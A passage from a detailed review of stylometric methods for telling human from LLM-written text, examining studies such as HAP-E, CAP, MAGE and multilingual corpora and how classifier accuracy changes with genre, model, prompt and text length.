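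Lexical diversity depends on how a model picks its words, though, so high diversity is not a fixed trait of machine text. *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts Generated by Humans and Large Language Models* (Zanotto and Aroyehun, 2025) analyzed RAID, a corpus with eight genres and 11 older models. The human texts had an average type-token ratio of 0.64, in the middle of the models' range. GPT-4 averaged 0.60 when it always chose the most probable next word and 0.65 when it chose at random according to the probabilities. For the base model Mistral 7B, a repetition penalty, which makes words less probable once the model has used them, raised the ratio from 0.60 to 0.85. These averages are not corrected for text length, but that 0.25 increase within one model is larger than most differences between models and people.

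GEN's main experiment used the same generation settings throughout. For Llama 8B, Shan and colleagues also tested three temperatures, which control how often a model picks less probable words, and lexical diversity ranked first at all three. They did not vary the repetition penalty, the setting that made the most difference in RAID.

### Stable rankings and stable accuracy

Shan and colleagues also removed one model at a time from the corpus and compared how the resulting classifiers ranked the features. The average rank correlation was 0.92, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. When they removed one genre at a time, the average was 0.83. Ten of the 14 features counted as evidence for the same class every time, including lexical diversity, entropy and burstiness, which counted as evidence of LLM text.

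These correlations are high partly because any two of the classifiers with one model removed share six of their seven models. Agreement was much weaker across the 14 separate conditions, with a median correlation of 0.43 and a low of −0.55 between GPT-OSS 120B and research abstracts. Feature importance also varied by genre. Lexical density was the most important feature for Reddit answers and WikiHow guides, but contributed about one point for Wikipedia articles and research abstracts.

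A stable feature ranking also does not mean that a classifier would be as accurate on a new model. When Shan and colleagues left out one model at a time, they tested each classifier on the seven models it had trained on, not on the one they had removed. Two models can share a ranking but need different decision boundaries. Suppose human texts average a lexical diversity of 0.55, one model's texts average 0.70 and another's average 0.60. Lexical diversity could be the best feature for detecting either model, but a classifier trained on the first would put its boundary at around 0.625 and label most of the second model's texts as human.

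### Are newer models harder to detect?

GEN includes a smaller experiment on two newer proprietary models, with 2,500 texts from each. Accuracy was 82.1% for Gemini-3-Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 98% for Llama 8B in the main experiment. This looks like strong evidence that newer models write more like people.

To test the effect of temperature, Shan and colleagues had Llama 8B write 1,000 texts at each of three settings. Classification accuracy was 82.2%, 80.7% and 79.5% from the lowest temperature to the highest. The main experiment used the middle setting, and accuracy for the same model was 17 points higher there. Shan and colleagues warn that the two accuracies are not comparable because the smaller test used a fixed subset of the prompts. The cause of the drop is unclear. Having fewer texts probably doesn't fully explain it, since the classifiers for a single model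 and genre also had only about 2,000 texts and averaged 97.2%, although handling one genre is easier.

No open model was tested under the same conditions as Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini, so we can't tell how much of the low accuracy is due to those two models and how much to whatever lowered the result for Llama 8B.

Lexical diversity was still the most useful feature for Gemini-3-Flash, but for GPT-5.4-mini it ranked fourth, behind the share of consonants, the Gunning Fog index and the share of vowels. The vowel and consonant shares add up to the share of characters that are letters, so these two shares may reflect digits, symbols or formatting rather than writing style.

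Park, Yu and Kim (2026), in *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features*, trained a classifier with five features on poems by people and GPT-4o, then tested it on seven other models. The newer GPT-5.2 was the easiest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.96, and the older Llama 3.1 70B was the hardest, with 0.73.

### Ten sentences of encyclopedia text

Classifiers can do even better on a single, well-defined kind of text than they do in GEN. *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples* (Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues, 2025) uses the openings of 2,424 Wikipedia articles, mostly ten sentences long (about 240 words and punctuation marks). Six older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Llama 3, Orca and Falcon) described the same subjects in ten sentences, given only their names.

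The researchers compared StyloMetrix, a ready-made set of 196 grammatical and lexical measures, with a set of 3,000 frequencies of words, parts of speech and grammatical relations, counted singly or in short sequences. Their classifier was LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They put all texts on the same subject in either the training set or the test set, so that the classifier was never tested on a subject it had seen in training.

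With StyloMetrix, accuracy at telling Wikipedia text from a single model's text ranged from 0.94 for GPT-4 to 0.99 for Llama 2 and Orca. With the 3,000 frequencies, it ranged from 0.98 to 1.00. Przystalski and colleagues summarize their two-way results as 0.79 to 1, but the 0.79 is for telling Llama 2 from Orca, which was much harder than telling human text from any model's.

They also had the classifier sort texts among all seven sources at once, and scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If *c* of *s* texts get the right label, $t_k$ texts belong to class *k* and the classifier assigns $p_k$ texts to it, then

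$$\text{MCC} = \frac{c\,s - \sum_k p_k t_k}{\sqrt{\left(s^2 - \sum_k p_k^2\right)\left(s^2 - \sum_k t_k^2\right)}}$$

A perfect classifier has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and one whose labels are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of about 0. When all seven classes are equally common and the classifier assigns them about equally often, the MCC is about (accuracy − 1/7) / (6/7). The classifier reached an MCC of 0.87 with the frequencies, which corresponds to about 89% accuracy, and 0.72 with StyloMetrix, or about 76%. Most errors confused one model with another. With the frequencies, the classifier recognized 98% of the Wikipedia texts.

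Some of this separation has little to do with differences between how people and machines write. The Wikipedia texts contained more dates and proper names, which is a difference in content. Grammar also varied more in the Wikipedia texts than in GPT-4's, and Przystalski and colleagues suggest this may be because several people had usually edited each article. More than half of the entries they collected came from a 2022 file labelled as Simple English Wikipedia, an edition for learners and children where editors are supposed to use basic vocabulary. The prompts did not ask the models for simple English. But GPT-4's overuse of "significant", "notable" and "despite" is consistent with other studies of its vocabulary.

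### French fiction and Japanese public comments

Separation also works in other languages. For *Stylometric Approach to AI-generated Texts*, Pawłowski and Walkowiak (2026) collected 744 passages of 15,000 to 20,000 characters from modern French-language novels by European and African authors. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, each summarized the passages in 500 words and then turned the summaries back into stories in the original author's style. This gave 3,255 machine texts with the same plots as the human ones.

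Pawłowski and Walkowiak used the frequencies of the *n* most common words as features, giving less weight to words that appear in more texts. To classify a text, they found the five texts with the most similar features and chose the most common label among those five. The table shows their accuracy on three tasks.

| Number of words | Human or LLM | Human or which of five LLMs | Which author wrote or inspired it |
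|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82.7% | 45.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 91.4% | 62.4% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 96.9% | 81.8% | 37.1% |
| 1,000 | 94.0% | 67.0% | 71.5% |
| 5,000 | 88.8% | 42.1% | 86.8% |

About 81% of the texts are by LLMs, so always answering "LLM" would score nearly as well as the five-word version. The 100-word version is still very good, with about one error in 30. About ten passages come from each novel, which may raise accuracy because the nearest neighbors of a human passage can be other passages from the same book.

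The same study unintentionally shows how sensitive style is to the prompt. The models often wrote too little, so the researchers sent a second prompt asking for a longer story. In a plot of the texts by their common words, the machine texts formed two separate groups, one for each way of prompting. A corpus that mixes the two without recording which texts got the second prompt would seem to contain twice as many kinds of machine writer as it does.

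In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared 100 Japanese comments that people had sent to government agencies with 350 that seven models wrote from a title and a role, such as "general citizen". They counted function words, pairs of parts of speech, and phrase patterns, which keep a phrase's function words and replace its content words with their parts of speech. A random forest mislabeled one of the 450 texts, a human comment. With all the features combined, texts by OpenAI's reasoning model o1 were no closer to the human comments than texts by GPT-4o.

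This corpus is small and covers only one genre, and the prompts gave the models no human comment to imitate. In earlier work that Zaitsu and colleagues cite, accuracy fell to about 90% when the prompt included an example. In *Detecting "large language models fingerprint" for Japanese texts generated by six LLMs* (2026), the same group used these features to tell six models, including GPT-5, apart in Japanese with 96% to 97% accuracy.

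### Genre, length and the number of features

Mixing genres makes detection harder when a model writes much like people do. For GPT-OSS 120B, Shan and colleagues got 79.5% accuracy with one classifier for all five genres, but an average of 90.2% with a separate classifier for each. This is probably because human stories and human abstracts differ a great deal, and a single classifier has to handle both. For Gemma 12B, whose texts are far from human ones in every genre, separate classifiers raised accuracy by less than a percentage point.

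Research abstracts were the hardest genre for four of the eight models, which Shan and colleagues attribute to the academic register. The prompts could also be responsible. Their sample prompt for abstracts asks the model to rephrase an existing one, so the model starts from human wording, whereas for stories it gets only a premise of a few sentences.

Detection becomes easier when the human and machine texts belong to different genres, because a classifier can use differences in genre rather than authorship. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026), for example, compared student reports with LLM-written journal prose. The features with the largest weights in its classifier were first-person pronouns, "be" as a main verb and "there is" or "there are", all of which made a text less likely to be classified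 as LLM-written. But students describing their own analysis will naturally write "we" and "there are 47 observations" whether or not LLMs avoid such phrases. Colando and colleagues did account for differences in text length between sources by leaving out the type-token ratio.

Accuracy in GEN shows no clear trend with text length. From the shortest quarter of the texts to the longest, it was 93.0%, 93.7%, 90.2% and 95.3%. Longer texts should be easier to classify because their rates are less noisy, but the quarters probably contain different mixtures of genres and models, which could hide a modest trend. A few hundred words are enough for this task within a corpus. Savoy recommends far more, 5,000, for identifying an author, but a detector has only two classes to choose between and thousands of examples of each.

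Adding features can help or hurt, depending on the classifier. On the Wikipedia texts, a single decision tree with four features scored between 0.82 and 0.96 against the six models, LightGBM with 196 features between 0.94 and 0.99, and LightGBM with 3,000 features between 0.98 and 1.00. In the French study, accuracy at telling human text from LLM text fell once the word list grew beyond 100 words. Decision trees can ignore features that don't help, while a nearest-neighbor classifier uses every word to measure similarity. In a list of 5,000 words, many reflect plot and setting, so the texts most similar to a human passage may well be the LLMs' retellings of it. This would also explain why accuracy at identifying the author kept rising.

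More features also give a classifier more chances to rely on accidents in how researchers collected the texts. When Przystalski and colleagues sorted texts among all seven sources, one of the most important features was the frequency of extra spaces, which Llama 2 tended to leave between words or at the start of a text. They removed the 83 features involving such spaces before they tested human texts against those of one model at a time.

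## Does a classifier trained on one parallel corpus work on another?

Reinhart and colleagues tested their HAP-E classifiers on two other sets of texts. Accuracy barely changed on the first, which they had assembled in the same way from different human writing. On the second, which differed from HAP-E in almost every respect, the best classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 71%, and the worst classifier did little better than guessing.

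### Seven sources at once

The first classifier, a random forest, used the 66 Biber features to identify which of seven sources had written a text (the human author or one of the six models). It was trained on a random 75% of the HAP-E documents and tested on the other 25%, which had the same mix of genres. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

The forest labelled 4.2% of the LLM texts as human and 9.8% of the human texts as LLM output. Because there were six LLM texts for every human one, these errors affected only about 5% of all texts. The remaining errors, around 85% of the total, confused one LLM with another, usually a different size of the same model. The forest could still tell the sizes apart to some extent. If it had always found the right pair of models and then guessed between them at random, its accuracy would have been about 54%.

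Because there were six LLM texts for every human text, more than a fifth of the texts that the forest labelled as human came from an LLM, even though it mislabelled only a small share of the LLM texts. With equal numbers of human and LLM texts and the same error rates, the figure would be about 4%. The imbalance may also explain why human texts had the higher error rate, since training mostly on LLM text can bias a classifier towards a machine label in uncertain cases.

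### The second corpus

For the cross-corpus tests, Reinhart and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model, using only that model's texts and the human ones, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

Their second corpus, the COCA AI Parallel corpus (CAP), is built from the Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA), which holds over a billion words. The researchers drew 1,500 texts from each of COCA's eight registers: spoken language, fiction, magazines, newspapers, academic journals, blogs, other web pages, and film and television subtitles. They used the same models and prompt as for HAP-E, and the same filtering, which left 9,615 of the 12,000 texts. Subtitles lost the largest share, about a third of their texts.

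COCA's compilers remove ten words in every 200 so that they can distribute copyrighted writing. This leaves two or three gaps in a 500-word passage, and the broken sentences can confuse the parser. Reinhart and colleagues built HAP-E to avoid this problem and chose its sources to approximate COCA's mix of registers. Because the two corpora are similar by design, training a classifier on one and testing it on the other is a fairly easy test of transfer.

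Each cell in the table gives the accuracy on the training corpus, followed by the accuracy on the other corpus.

| Model | Forest, HAP-E → CAP | Forest, CAP → HAP-E | Lasso, HAP-E → CAP | Lasso, CAP → HAP-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.3% → 98.4% | 98.9% → 97.4% | 96.5% → 95.3% | 95.9% → 95.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 98.7% → 98.2% | 99.2% → 97.5% | 96.9% → 96.2% | 96.7% → 96.3% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 94.5% → 93.5% | 94.6% → 91.8% | 92.1% → 90.2% | 91.1% → 90.7% |
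| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 95.5% → 95.3% | 96.1% → 94.1% | 92.9% → 91.9% | 92.4% → 91.8% |
| Llama 3 70B base | 93.0% → 94.6% | 95.8% → 89.1% | 75.6% → 75.3% | 77.2% → 73.2% |
| Llama 3 8B base | 94.0% → 93.6% | 95.6% → 89.4% | 76.3% → 75.3% | 77.6% → 73.8% |

The researchers call the first figures "training" accuracies. A forest usually labels almost all of its own training texts correctly. The forests' figures are lower than that, so they are probably estimates from texts that the individual trees had not seen.

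Reinhart and colleagues report that the forests were typically 93% to 98% accurate, even across corpora. Most of the table fits that range, but forests trained on CAP were 89% accurate on HAP-E's base-model texts.

The human texts in HAP-E and CAP come from substantially different sources. Reinhart notes that HAP-E's fiction comes from Project Gutenberg, whose books are out of copyright and typically date from before the 1930s. A classifier trained on it could learn to treat old-fashioned grammar as a sign of a human author. CAP's fiction is contemporary, and its spoken texts are transcripts of unscripted news shows instead of podcasts. Since accuracy held up on CAP, the classifier cannot be relying much on old-fashioned grammar.

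A quarter of the CAP texts are magazine articles and general web pages, two registers that HAP-E does not have. The GPT-4o forest trained on HAP-E mislabelled only 1.6% of the CAP texts. Even if all of those errors were in these two registers, it would have labelled about 94% of their texts correctly.

Forests did slightly worse in the other direction. Those trained on CAP lost 1.5 to 2.8 points on HAP-E for the instruction-tuned models and more than 6 points for the base models. The words missing from COCA may be the cause. They leave gaps in the human continuations, while a model's continuation has none unless the model imitates the gaps in the opening it was given. A forest could learn to treat broken sentences as a sign of a human author, but HAP-E has no such sentences. All six forests were more accurate within CAP than within HAP-E, which fits this explanation. But the lasso regressions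 for the instruction-tuned models were slightly less accurate within CAP, so this is only a guess.

### Forests and lasso on base models

When tested on the other corpus, the forests beat the lasso by only about one to three points for the instruction-tuned models, but by 16 to 19 points for the base models. On average, the base models use most features at close to human rates, so the lasso's weighted sum has little signal to use, but the forests still detected differences between base-model and human texts.

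Reinhart and colleagues attribute the gap to interactions between features. The patterns the random forests learned carry over to another corpus, since their accuracy on base-model texts stayed between 89% and 95% on the corpus they had not trained on.

The other possible explanation is that very high and very low values of a single feature both suggest LLM text. This fits the Llama base models well, because they tend to repeat themselves. If a model gets stuck on a 20-word sentence with one contraction, its text has 50 contractions per 1,000 words. Another text, stuck on a different sentence, may have none. The average over many such texts can still match the human average. Giving the lasso the square of each standardised feature, but no products of two features, would test this explanation. If the lasso's accuracy then rose to the forests' level, interactions between features would not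 be needed to explain the gap.

### Abstracts by GPT-3.5

The third set of texts came from M4, a corpus from other researchers. Reinhart and colleagues took its real abstracts from the preprint archive arXiv and the abstracts that GPT-3.5 wrote from a preprint's title alone, and applied the pairwise forests to them without retraining.

| LLM in the training texts | Forest trained on HAP-E | Forest trained on CAP |
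|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.6% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 60.8% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 68.2% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.6% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3 70B base | 51.2% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3 8B base | 51.9% | 51.5% |

All the forests scored between 92% and 99% on the corpora they were trained on. On another corpus, those trained on text from instruction-tuned models scored between 58% and 71%, and those trained on text from base models scored about 50%.

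The forests for Llama 3 70B and its instruction-tuned version were trained on the same human texts and tested on the same abstracts, so the 17-point difference between them in the table's HAP-E column must come from the LLM texts in their training sets. Reinhart and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models share stylistic features, some of which also appear in GPT-3.5's writing. The differences between base-model and human texts did not help recognize GPT-3.5. This is expected if the forests identify base models by their repetition, since a tuned model rarely gets stuck in a loop when writing a short abstract.

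Training on text from another model by GPT-3.5's developer did not reliably help. The forest trained on GPT-4o Mini's text did worse than the forests for both instruction-tuned Llama models when the training corpus was HAP-E, but better than both when it was CAP.

That reversal is a reason for caution about the earlier result. The forests for Llama 3 70B Instruct looked almost interchangeable when Reinhart and colleagues tested them on each other's corpora, where they scored 93.5% and 91.8%, but their scores on the abstracts were nine points apart. Two classifiers can perform similarly on texts like their training data and still have learned different things that matter only on less similar texts.

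Reinhart and colleagues report only accuracy for this test, so we do not know whether the random forests mostly mislabeled human text as machine-written or machine text as human. We also do not know whether they still ranked the abstracts well but used the wrong thresholds.

### What changed in each test

The next table compares the three tests for a forest trained on HAP-E to recognize GPT-4o.

| | Held-out HAP-E texts | CAP | M4 abstracts |
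|---|---|---|---|
| Human source | Same | **Changed:** COCA, with ten words in every 200 missing | **Changed:** arXiv preprints |
| Genre | Same six genres | Mostly the same, plus magazines and web pages | **Changed:** scientific abstracts only |
| Generator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | **Changed:** GPT-3.5 |
| Prompt | 500 words of human text to continue | Same | **Changed:** a title |
| Text length | About 500 words | Same | **Changed:** an abstract, usually much shorter |
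| Features | Biber features | Same | Same |
| Accuracy | 98.3% | 98.4% | 70.6% |

Continuations had nearly the same average length in HAP-E and CAP. GPT-4o's averaged 543 words in both corpora, and Llama 3 8B Instruct's averaged 444 words in one and 443 in the other. Both corpora also use the same filter for failed continuations, so good transfer from one to the other doesn't show how well a classifier would work on writing that models decline to continue, such as violent or sexually explicit texts.

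The CAP test shows that the classifiers do not depend on one particular collection of human texts. The M4 test is much broader, which makes the drop there hard to explain. Reinhart and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to generalize across LLMs or to different registers, but the change in LLMs, registers or text length could be enough on its own to cause the drop.

Genre, generator and text length could each cause errors. Human abstracts are dense and full of nouns, so a random forest that has learned to treat nominalizations as a sign of LLM writing may label many of them as machine-written. GPT-3.5 is older than every model in the training data and may have different stylistic patterns. Length could matter because feature rates measured on short texts are noisy.

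The change of prompt might even have helped the classifier. GPT-3.5 was given only a title and had no human passage to imitate, which could make its style easier to recognize. If so, the other changes reduced performance by more than 28 points.

Separating these causes would require changing them one at a time. For example, GPT-4o could write abstracts from the same titles, which would change only the generator in the M4 test, or GPT-3.5 could continue HAP-E's openings. Another test needs no new texts. The Biber counts for HAP-E are public, so anyone can train a classifier on GPT-4o's continuations and test it on Llama's, with the human texts, prompt and intended length unchanged.

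### Later work on HAP-E

A later experiment varies genre and keeps most other factors fixed. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, took 100 HAP-E texts from each of the six genres and used the original continuations by GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B Instruct. The task was to identify the human continuation in each pair. Abbas used a style embedding, a neural network that converts a text into a list of numbers. Other researchers had trained it on Reddit posts to place texts by the same author close together. The method picks the continuation that is closer to the opening, so it needs no labelled examples of LLM writing.

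Against GPT-4o, it was right 81.5% of the time overall. That average hides an enormous range:

| Genre | Style embedding, human or GPT-4o | Style embedding, human or Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken | 100% | 100% |
| TV and film scripts | 95% | 88% |
| Blogs | 85% | 85% |
| News | 84% | 88% |
| Fiction | 70% | 67% |
| Academic | 55% | 55% |

With 100 texts per genre, 55% is compatible with guessing. The spoken texts may have been easy because real podcast transcripts are messy and a model's version is tidier, but Abbas did not test this. Abbas also asked GPT-4o to pick the human continuation, and its strengths were nearly the opposite. When the alternative was its own writing, GPT-4o was right for 96% of the fiction but only 33% of the spoken texts.

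These results make genre a more plausible cause of the M4 drop, since academic prose was the hardest genre for the embedding even with the generator, prompt and length held constant. They don't settle the question, because a method that measures similarity to an opening may not share the weaknesses of a random forest trained on Biber features. Biber features can work very well on academic prose when the classifier is trained on that genre. Colando and colleagues' classifier mislabelled only two LLM texts in its test set as expert writing, although the experts' articles were not matched to the LLM texts.

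Newer models raise a different problem, because their stylometric features may differ from those of older models. Mansfield, Laudenbach and Brown (2026), in *Beyond the “Feeling” of AI*, describe HAP-E-2, in which 12 models continue the same 8,290 human texts. They measured emotional tone with a neural network trained on 58,000 Reddit comments, which gives each sentence a probability for each of 28 categories, such as approval or admiration, that can overlap. In the academic texts, approval was 8.3% for human writers, 31.7% for GPT-4o and 16.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Admiration was 1.0% for humans, 5.5% for GPT-4o and 0.8% for GPT-5 Mini.

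Mansfield and colleagues did not train a detector, and tone is not a Biber feature, but their figures show how a detector trained on one model can fail on another. A classifier that used only approval, with its boundary at 20%, halfway between the human and GPT-4o averages, would classify a typical GPT-5 Mini text as human. Admiration would work even less well, because a high value would be strong evidence for GPT-4o but very slight evidence against GPT-5 Mini. Size may explain part of the difference between the two models, since GPT-5 Mini is the smaller version of its generation, although GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini differed little in grammar.

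Colando and colleagues trained directly on text from newer models, which avoids this problem but does not test whether an older classifier would have worked on that text. They also ran a different kind of test using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sums of features that best separate known groups relative to the variation within each group. They trained a version of it on complete documents (student reports from before ChatGPT, expert articles and LLM texts) and then applied it to fifths of the student reports.

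Those early reports average about 1,800 words and punctuation marks, so each fifth has around 360. The classifier gave the middle fifth an average probability of 97.2% of belonging with the student reports. For the opening fifth, the average was 32.6%, with a standard deviation of 44 points. A spread that wide around that average means most openings scored close to 0 or 100%, so the classifier placed roughly two-thirds of them in the wrong group. The excerpts came from the same students and assignment, so only the section and the length had changed.

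The openings overlapped in style with the expert articles, so these errors were not necessarily false accusations of LLM use. But they do affect how we read the reports from 2024 and 2025. The openings of those reports averaged 26.9%, only about six points lower than the openings from before ChatGPT, so that figure alone doesn't show that students have stopped writing their own introductions.

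## Does detection hold on unseen genres and unseen models?

When the genre or the model is new, a stylometric classifier still scores most machine texts as more machine-like than most human ones, but its cutoff for separating them is often wrong. El Attar and colleagues tested new genres and new models separately and together, whereas the M4 test of the HAP-E classifiers changed genre, model, prompt and length at once.

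### The benchmark and the eight tests

The texts come from the *MAGE* benchmark (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023). Its human texts come from ten datasets, which the researchers call domains: arguments from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, Yelp reviews, two news collections (XSum and TLDR), Reddit explanations (ELI5), two story collections (WritingPrompts and ROCStories), everyday-reasoning passages (HellaSwag), Wikipedia paragraphs (SQuAD) and research abstracts (SciGen). The machine texts come from 27 models in seven families.

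El Attar and colleagues kept only the machine texts that continue a 30-word human opening, so that the prompt type would not vary. They also added three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Scout and GLM-5.2. The other 27 date from 2023 or earlier, so the averages below mostly describe old models, several with well under a billion parameters.

The researchers trained their linear SVM on six of the seven model families and tested it on human texts and texts from the seventh. They repeated this for each family and averaged the results. They left out domains in the same way, except that the human half of the test was also new to the classifier. The table lists all eight tests.

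| Training texts | Test texts | Classifiers | Mean macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One domain, one model | Same domain and model | 300 | 0.787 |
| All domains, one family | Same domains and family | 7 | 0.741 |
| One domain, all models | Same domain and models | 10 | 0.903 |
| All domains, all models | Same domains and models | 1 | 0.832 |
| All domains, six families | The missing family | 7 | 0.624 |
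| Nine domains, all models | The missing domain | 10 | 0.800 |
| Nine domains, six families | The missing family in the missing domain | 70 | 0.602 |
| All domains, all models | Four new domains, with text by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol | 1 | 0.811 |

### Leaving out a model family

Mean macro F1 fell from 0.741 to 0.624 when the classifier had not trained on the family it was tested on.

| Family | Models | Trained on this family | Trained on the other six | Change |
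|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9 | 0.913 | 0.715 | −0.199 |
| LLaMA | 6 | 0.786 | 0.692 | −0.094 |
| FLAN-T5 | 5 | 0.766 | 0.670 | −0.096 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0.555 | 0.610 | +0.055 |
| BigScience | 3 | 0.656 | 0.594 | −0.063 |
| GLM | 2 | 0.627 | 0.562 | −0.065 |
| EleutherAI | 2 | 0.881 | 0.527 | −0.354 |

In the column for unseen families, a family with more models never scores lower than one with fewer, probably because of class balance. The ChangeMyView test texts, for example, include 2,403 by people and only about 80 by each model. A family of two models has so few texts that false alarms easily outnumber correct detections, which lowers macro F1. The order of the families in that column is therefore weak evidence of which one writes most like people.

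GLM's scores fit this explanation. In an earlier version of the study, the GLM family had only one model and averaged 0.481 in the tests that left out both family and domain. With GLM-5.2 added, its average rose to 0.546, while EleutherAI, which gained no models, stayed at 0.510. But GLM-5.2 may simply be easier to detect than the older GLM model.

The change within each row is more informative. Detection fell most for EleutherAI and OPT, and El Attar and colleagues infer that these families have distinctive features that a classifier learns only by training on them. OpenAI's models were easier to detect after training on other developers' models. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's texts share markers with other LLMs' texts, which a classifier can learn from varied training data. The amount of data could also explain the improvement, since one classifier learned from the output of three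 models and the other from that of 27.

### Leaving out a domain

Mean macro F1 fell from 0.903 to 0.800 on unseen domains. These test sets were about half human and half machine, so class balance distorts the scores much less. Four domains account for most of the loss: ROCStories (0.931 to 0.698), HellaSwag (0.957 to 0.745), TLDR (0.916 to 0.713) and SQuAD (0.803 to 0.658). SciGen gained 0.012, and the remaining domains each lost less than 0.09.

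Training on a similar genre did not reliably help. The classifier did badly on ROCStories although it had trained on the other story collection, and on TLDR although it had trained on XSum's news articles. SciGen was the only scientific domain, yet the classifier did slightly better on it without training on any of it.

Text length explains the losses better. El Attar and colleagues compared the human texts of different domains using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution would have to move to match another. ROCStories, HellaSwag, TLDR and WritingPrompts stood out most, mainly in their raw counts of characters, words and syllables, and the first three had the largest losses. The researchers divided most features by word count but not these raw counts, so a classifier that has learned what counts as short for a news article or review can easily misjudge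 a story of a few sentences.

### When both are new

The last two tests in the table both used a new family and a new domain. The SVM's average recall for the two classes was almost the same in both (0.808 and 0.812), although its scores were very different (0.602 and 0.811).

Most of the gap in macro F1 comes from the proportion of human texts. Across the 70 tests on missing pairs, human texts outnumbered machine texts by roughly eight to one. At that ratio, the reported accuracy of 69% and average recall of 0.808 imply that the classifiers recognized about 96% of the machine texts but only about 65% of the human ones. In a test set of 800 human and 100 machine texts, they would label 96 machine texts correctly and wrongly flag 280 human ones. Macro F1 would be about 0.60, compared with about 0.80 if the set had 800 of each and the error rates stayed the same.

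The second test was much closer to balanced. Li and colleagues had taken 200 items from each of four further datasets and used GPT-4 to write machine versions. El Attar and colleagues added versions by the much newer GPT-5.6-sol. The test was also a less strict test of new models, because the training texts included output from GPT-3.5 and two other OpenAI models.

The average of 0.811 hides very uneven results:

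| Domain | Macro F1, GPT-4 | Macro F1, GPT-5.6-sol | AUROC, GPT-4 | AUROC, GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail news | 0.979 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.905 | 0.815 | 0.985 | 0.874 |
| PubMed answers | 0.885 | 0.806 | 0.984 | 0.874 |
| DialogSum dialogues | 0.488 | 0.443 | 0.828 | 0.758 |
| All four together | 0.828 | 0.780 | 0.923 | 0.843 |

The classifier was nearly perfect on news but no better than chance on everyday dialogues, a genre that MAGE does not include. The average would have been much lower on a separate set with more dialogue and less news. Scores on the 70 missing pairs were just as uneven, ranging from 0.335 for EleutherAI's versions of SQuAD to 0.872 for OPT's versions of SciGen. GPT-5.6-sol was harder to detect than GPT-4 in every genre except news.

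The two tests rank in the opposite order on AUROC, with 0.951 on the missing pairs and 0.883 on the separate set. If both classes' scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.951 would allow a threshold that labels about 88% of each class correctly, and an AUROC of 0.883 would allow about 80%. The classifier achieved roughly 80% on the separate set, but the SVM's average recall on the missing pairs was 0.808, well short of 88%, so its threshold was badly placed for them. The AUROCs differ partly because the missing-pair figure averages tests on one domain at a time, while the other figure pools four domains. Typical scores differ between domains, which lowers a pooled AUROC. For GPT-4, the AUROC averages 0.949 when the four domains are tested separately and is 0.923 when they are pooled.

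### Comparison with Longformer

El Attar and colleagues retrained three of MAGE's original detectors, Longformer, FastText and GLTR, on their extended benchmark. Longformer is the neural network for long texts that did slightly better than the SVM within the corpus. FastText learns from pairs of neighboring words, and GLTR counts how many of a text's words are among the top predictions of GPT-2, an older language model.

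| Detector | Macro F1, within MAGE | Macro F1, separate set | AUROC, within MAGE | AUROC, separate set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, 284 features | 0.832 | 0.811 | 0.969 | 0.883 |
| Longformer | 0.907 | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.892 |
| FastText | 0.741 | 0.605 | 0.776 | 0.634 |
| GLTR | 0.458 | 0.498 | 0.729 | 0.624 |

The SVM transferred far better than Longformer by macro F1, but Longformer stayed slightly ahead by AUROC. The SVM's advantage is therefore mainly that its threshold happened to suit the new texts. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, Longformer's AUROC of 0.892 would allow an average recall of about 0.81 with a well-placed threshold, equal to the SVM's and above Longformer's actual 0.717.

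In 2023, Li and colleagues found that their Longformer detector wrongly flagged 62% of human texts from unseen domains, although its AUROC was 0.93. They reset the threshold using 0.1% of the texts from the target domains, which for ChangeMyView meant four texts. This raised average recall on the unseen domains from 68% to 82%. An adjusted threshold also raised it from 76% to 87% on the GPT-4 set. Resetting the threshold requires a few texts of known origin from the new domain, which a teacher grading unfamiliar essays may not have.

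Most of the errors are on human texts, which fits Zanotto and Aroyehun's finding that style varies more across domains in human writing than in machine writing. Human texts from a new domain are therefore more likely to fall outside what a classifier has learned to classify as human.

### Why three features can do better than 284

El Attar and colleagues divided the 284 features into eleven groups, such as parts of speech, emotion words and named entities, and retrained the SVM leaving out one group at a time. The group they call lexical richness was by far the most important for transfer. It has only three features: the type-token ratio, lexical density and the number of words in a text that occur nowhere else in the dataset. Macro F1 on the separate set fell from 0.811 to 0.575 without these three features and rose to 0.894 when the SVM used only them.

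The lexical richness features mattered much less when the classifier had trained on the family it was tested on. Removing them changed macro F1 by only +0.003 for OpenAI and −0.008 for LLaMA, compared with losses of 0.121 and 0.180 when those families were missing from training. A classifier trained on a family can apparently use other traits of that family in place of lexical richness, but those traits do not help with an unfamiliar family. When a domain was missing from training, removing lexical richness lowered macro F1 by between 0.020 (SQuAD) and 0.278 (XSum). Removing any other feature group lowered it by less than 0.09 in every missing domain.

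Vocabulary was also important in GEN, where lexical diversity was the most useful feature overall. In RAID, however, the human average fell in the middle of the models' range.

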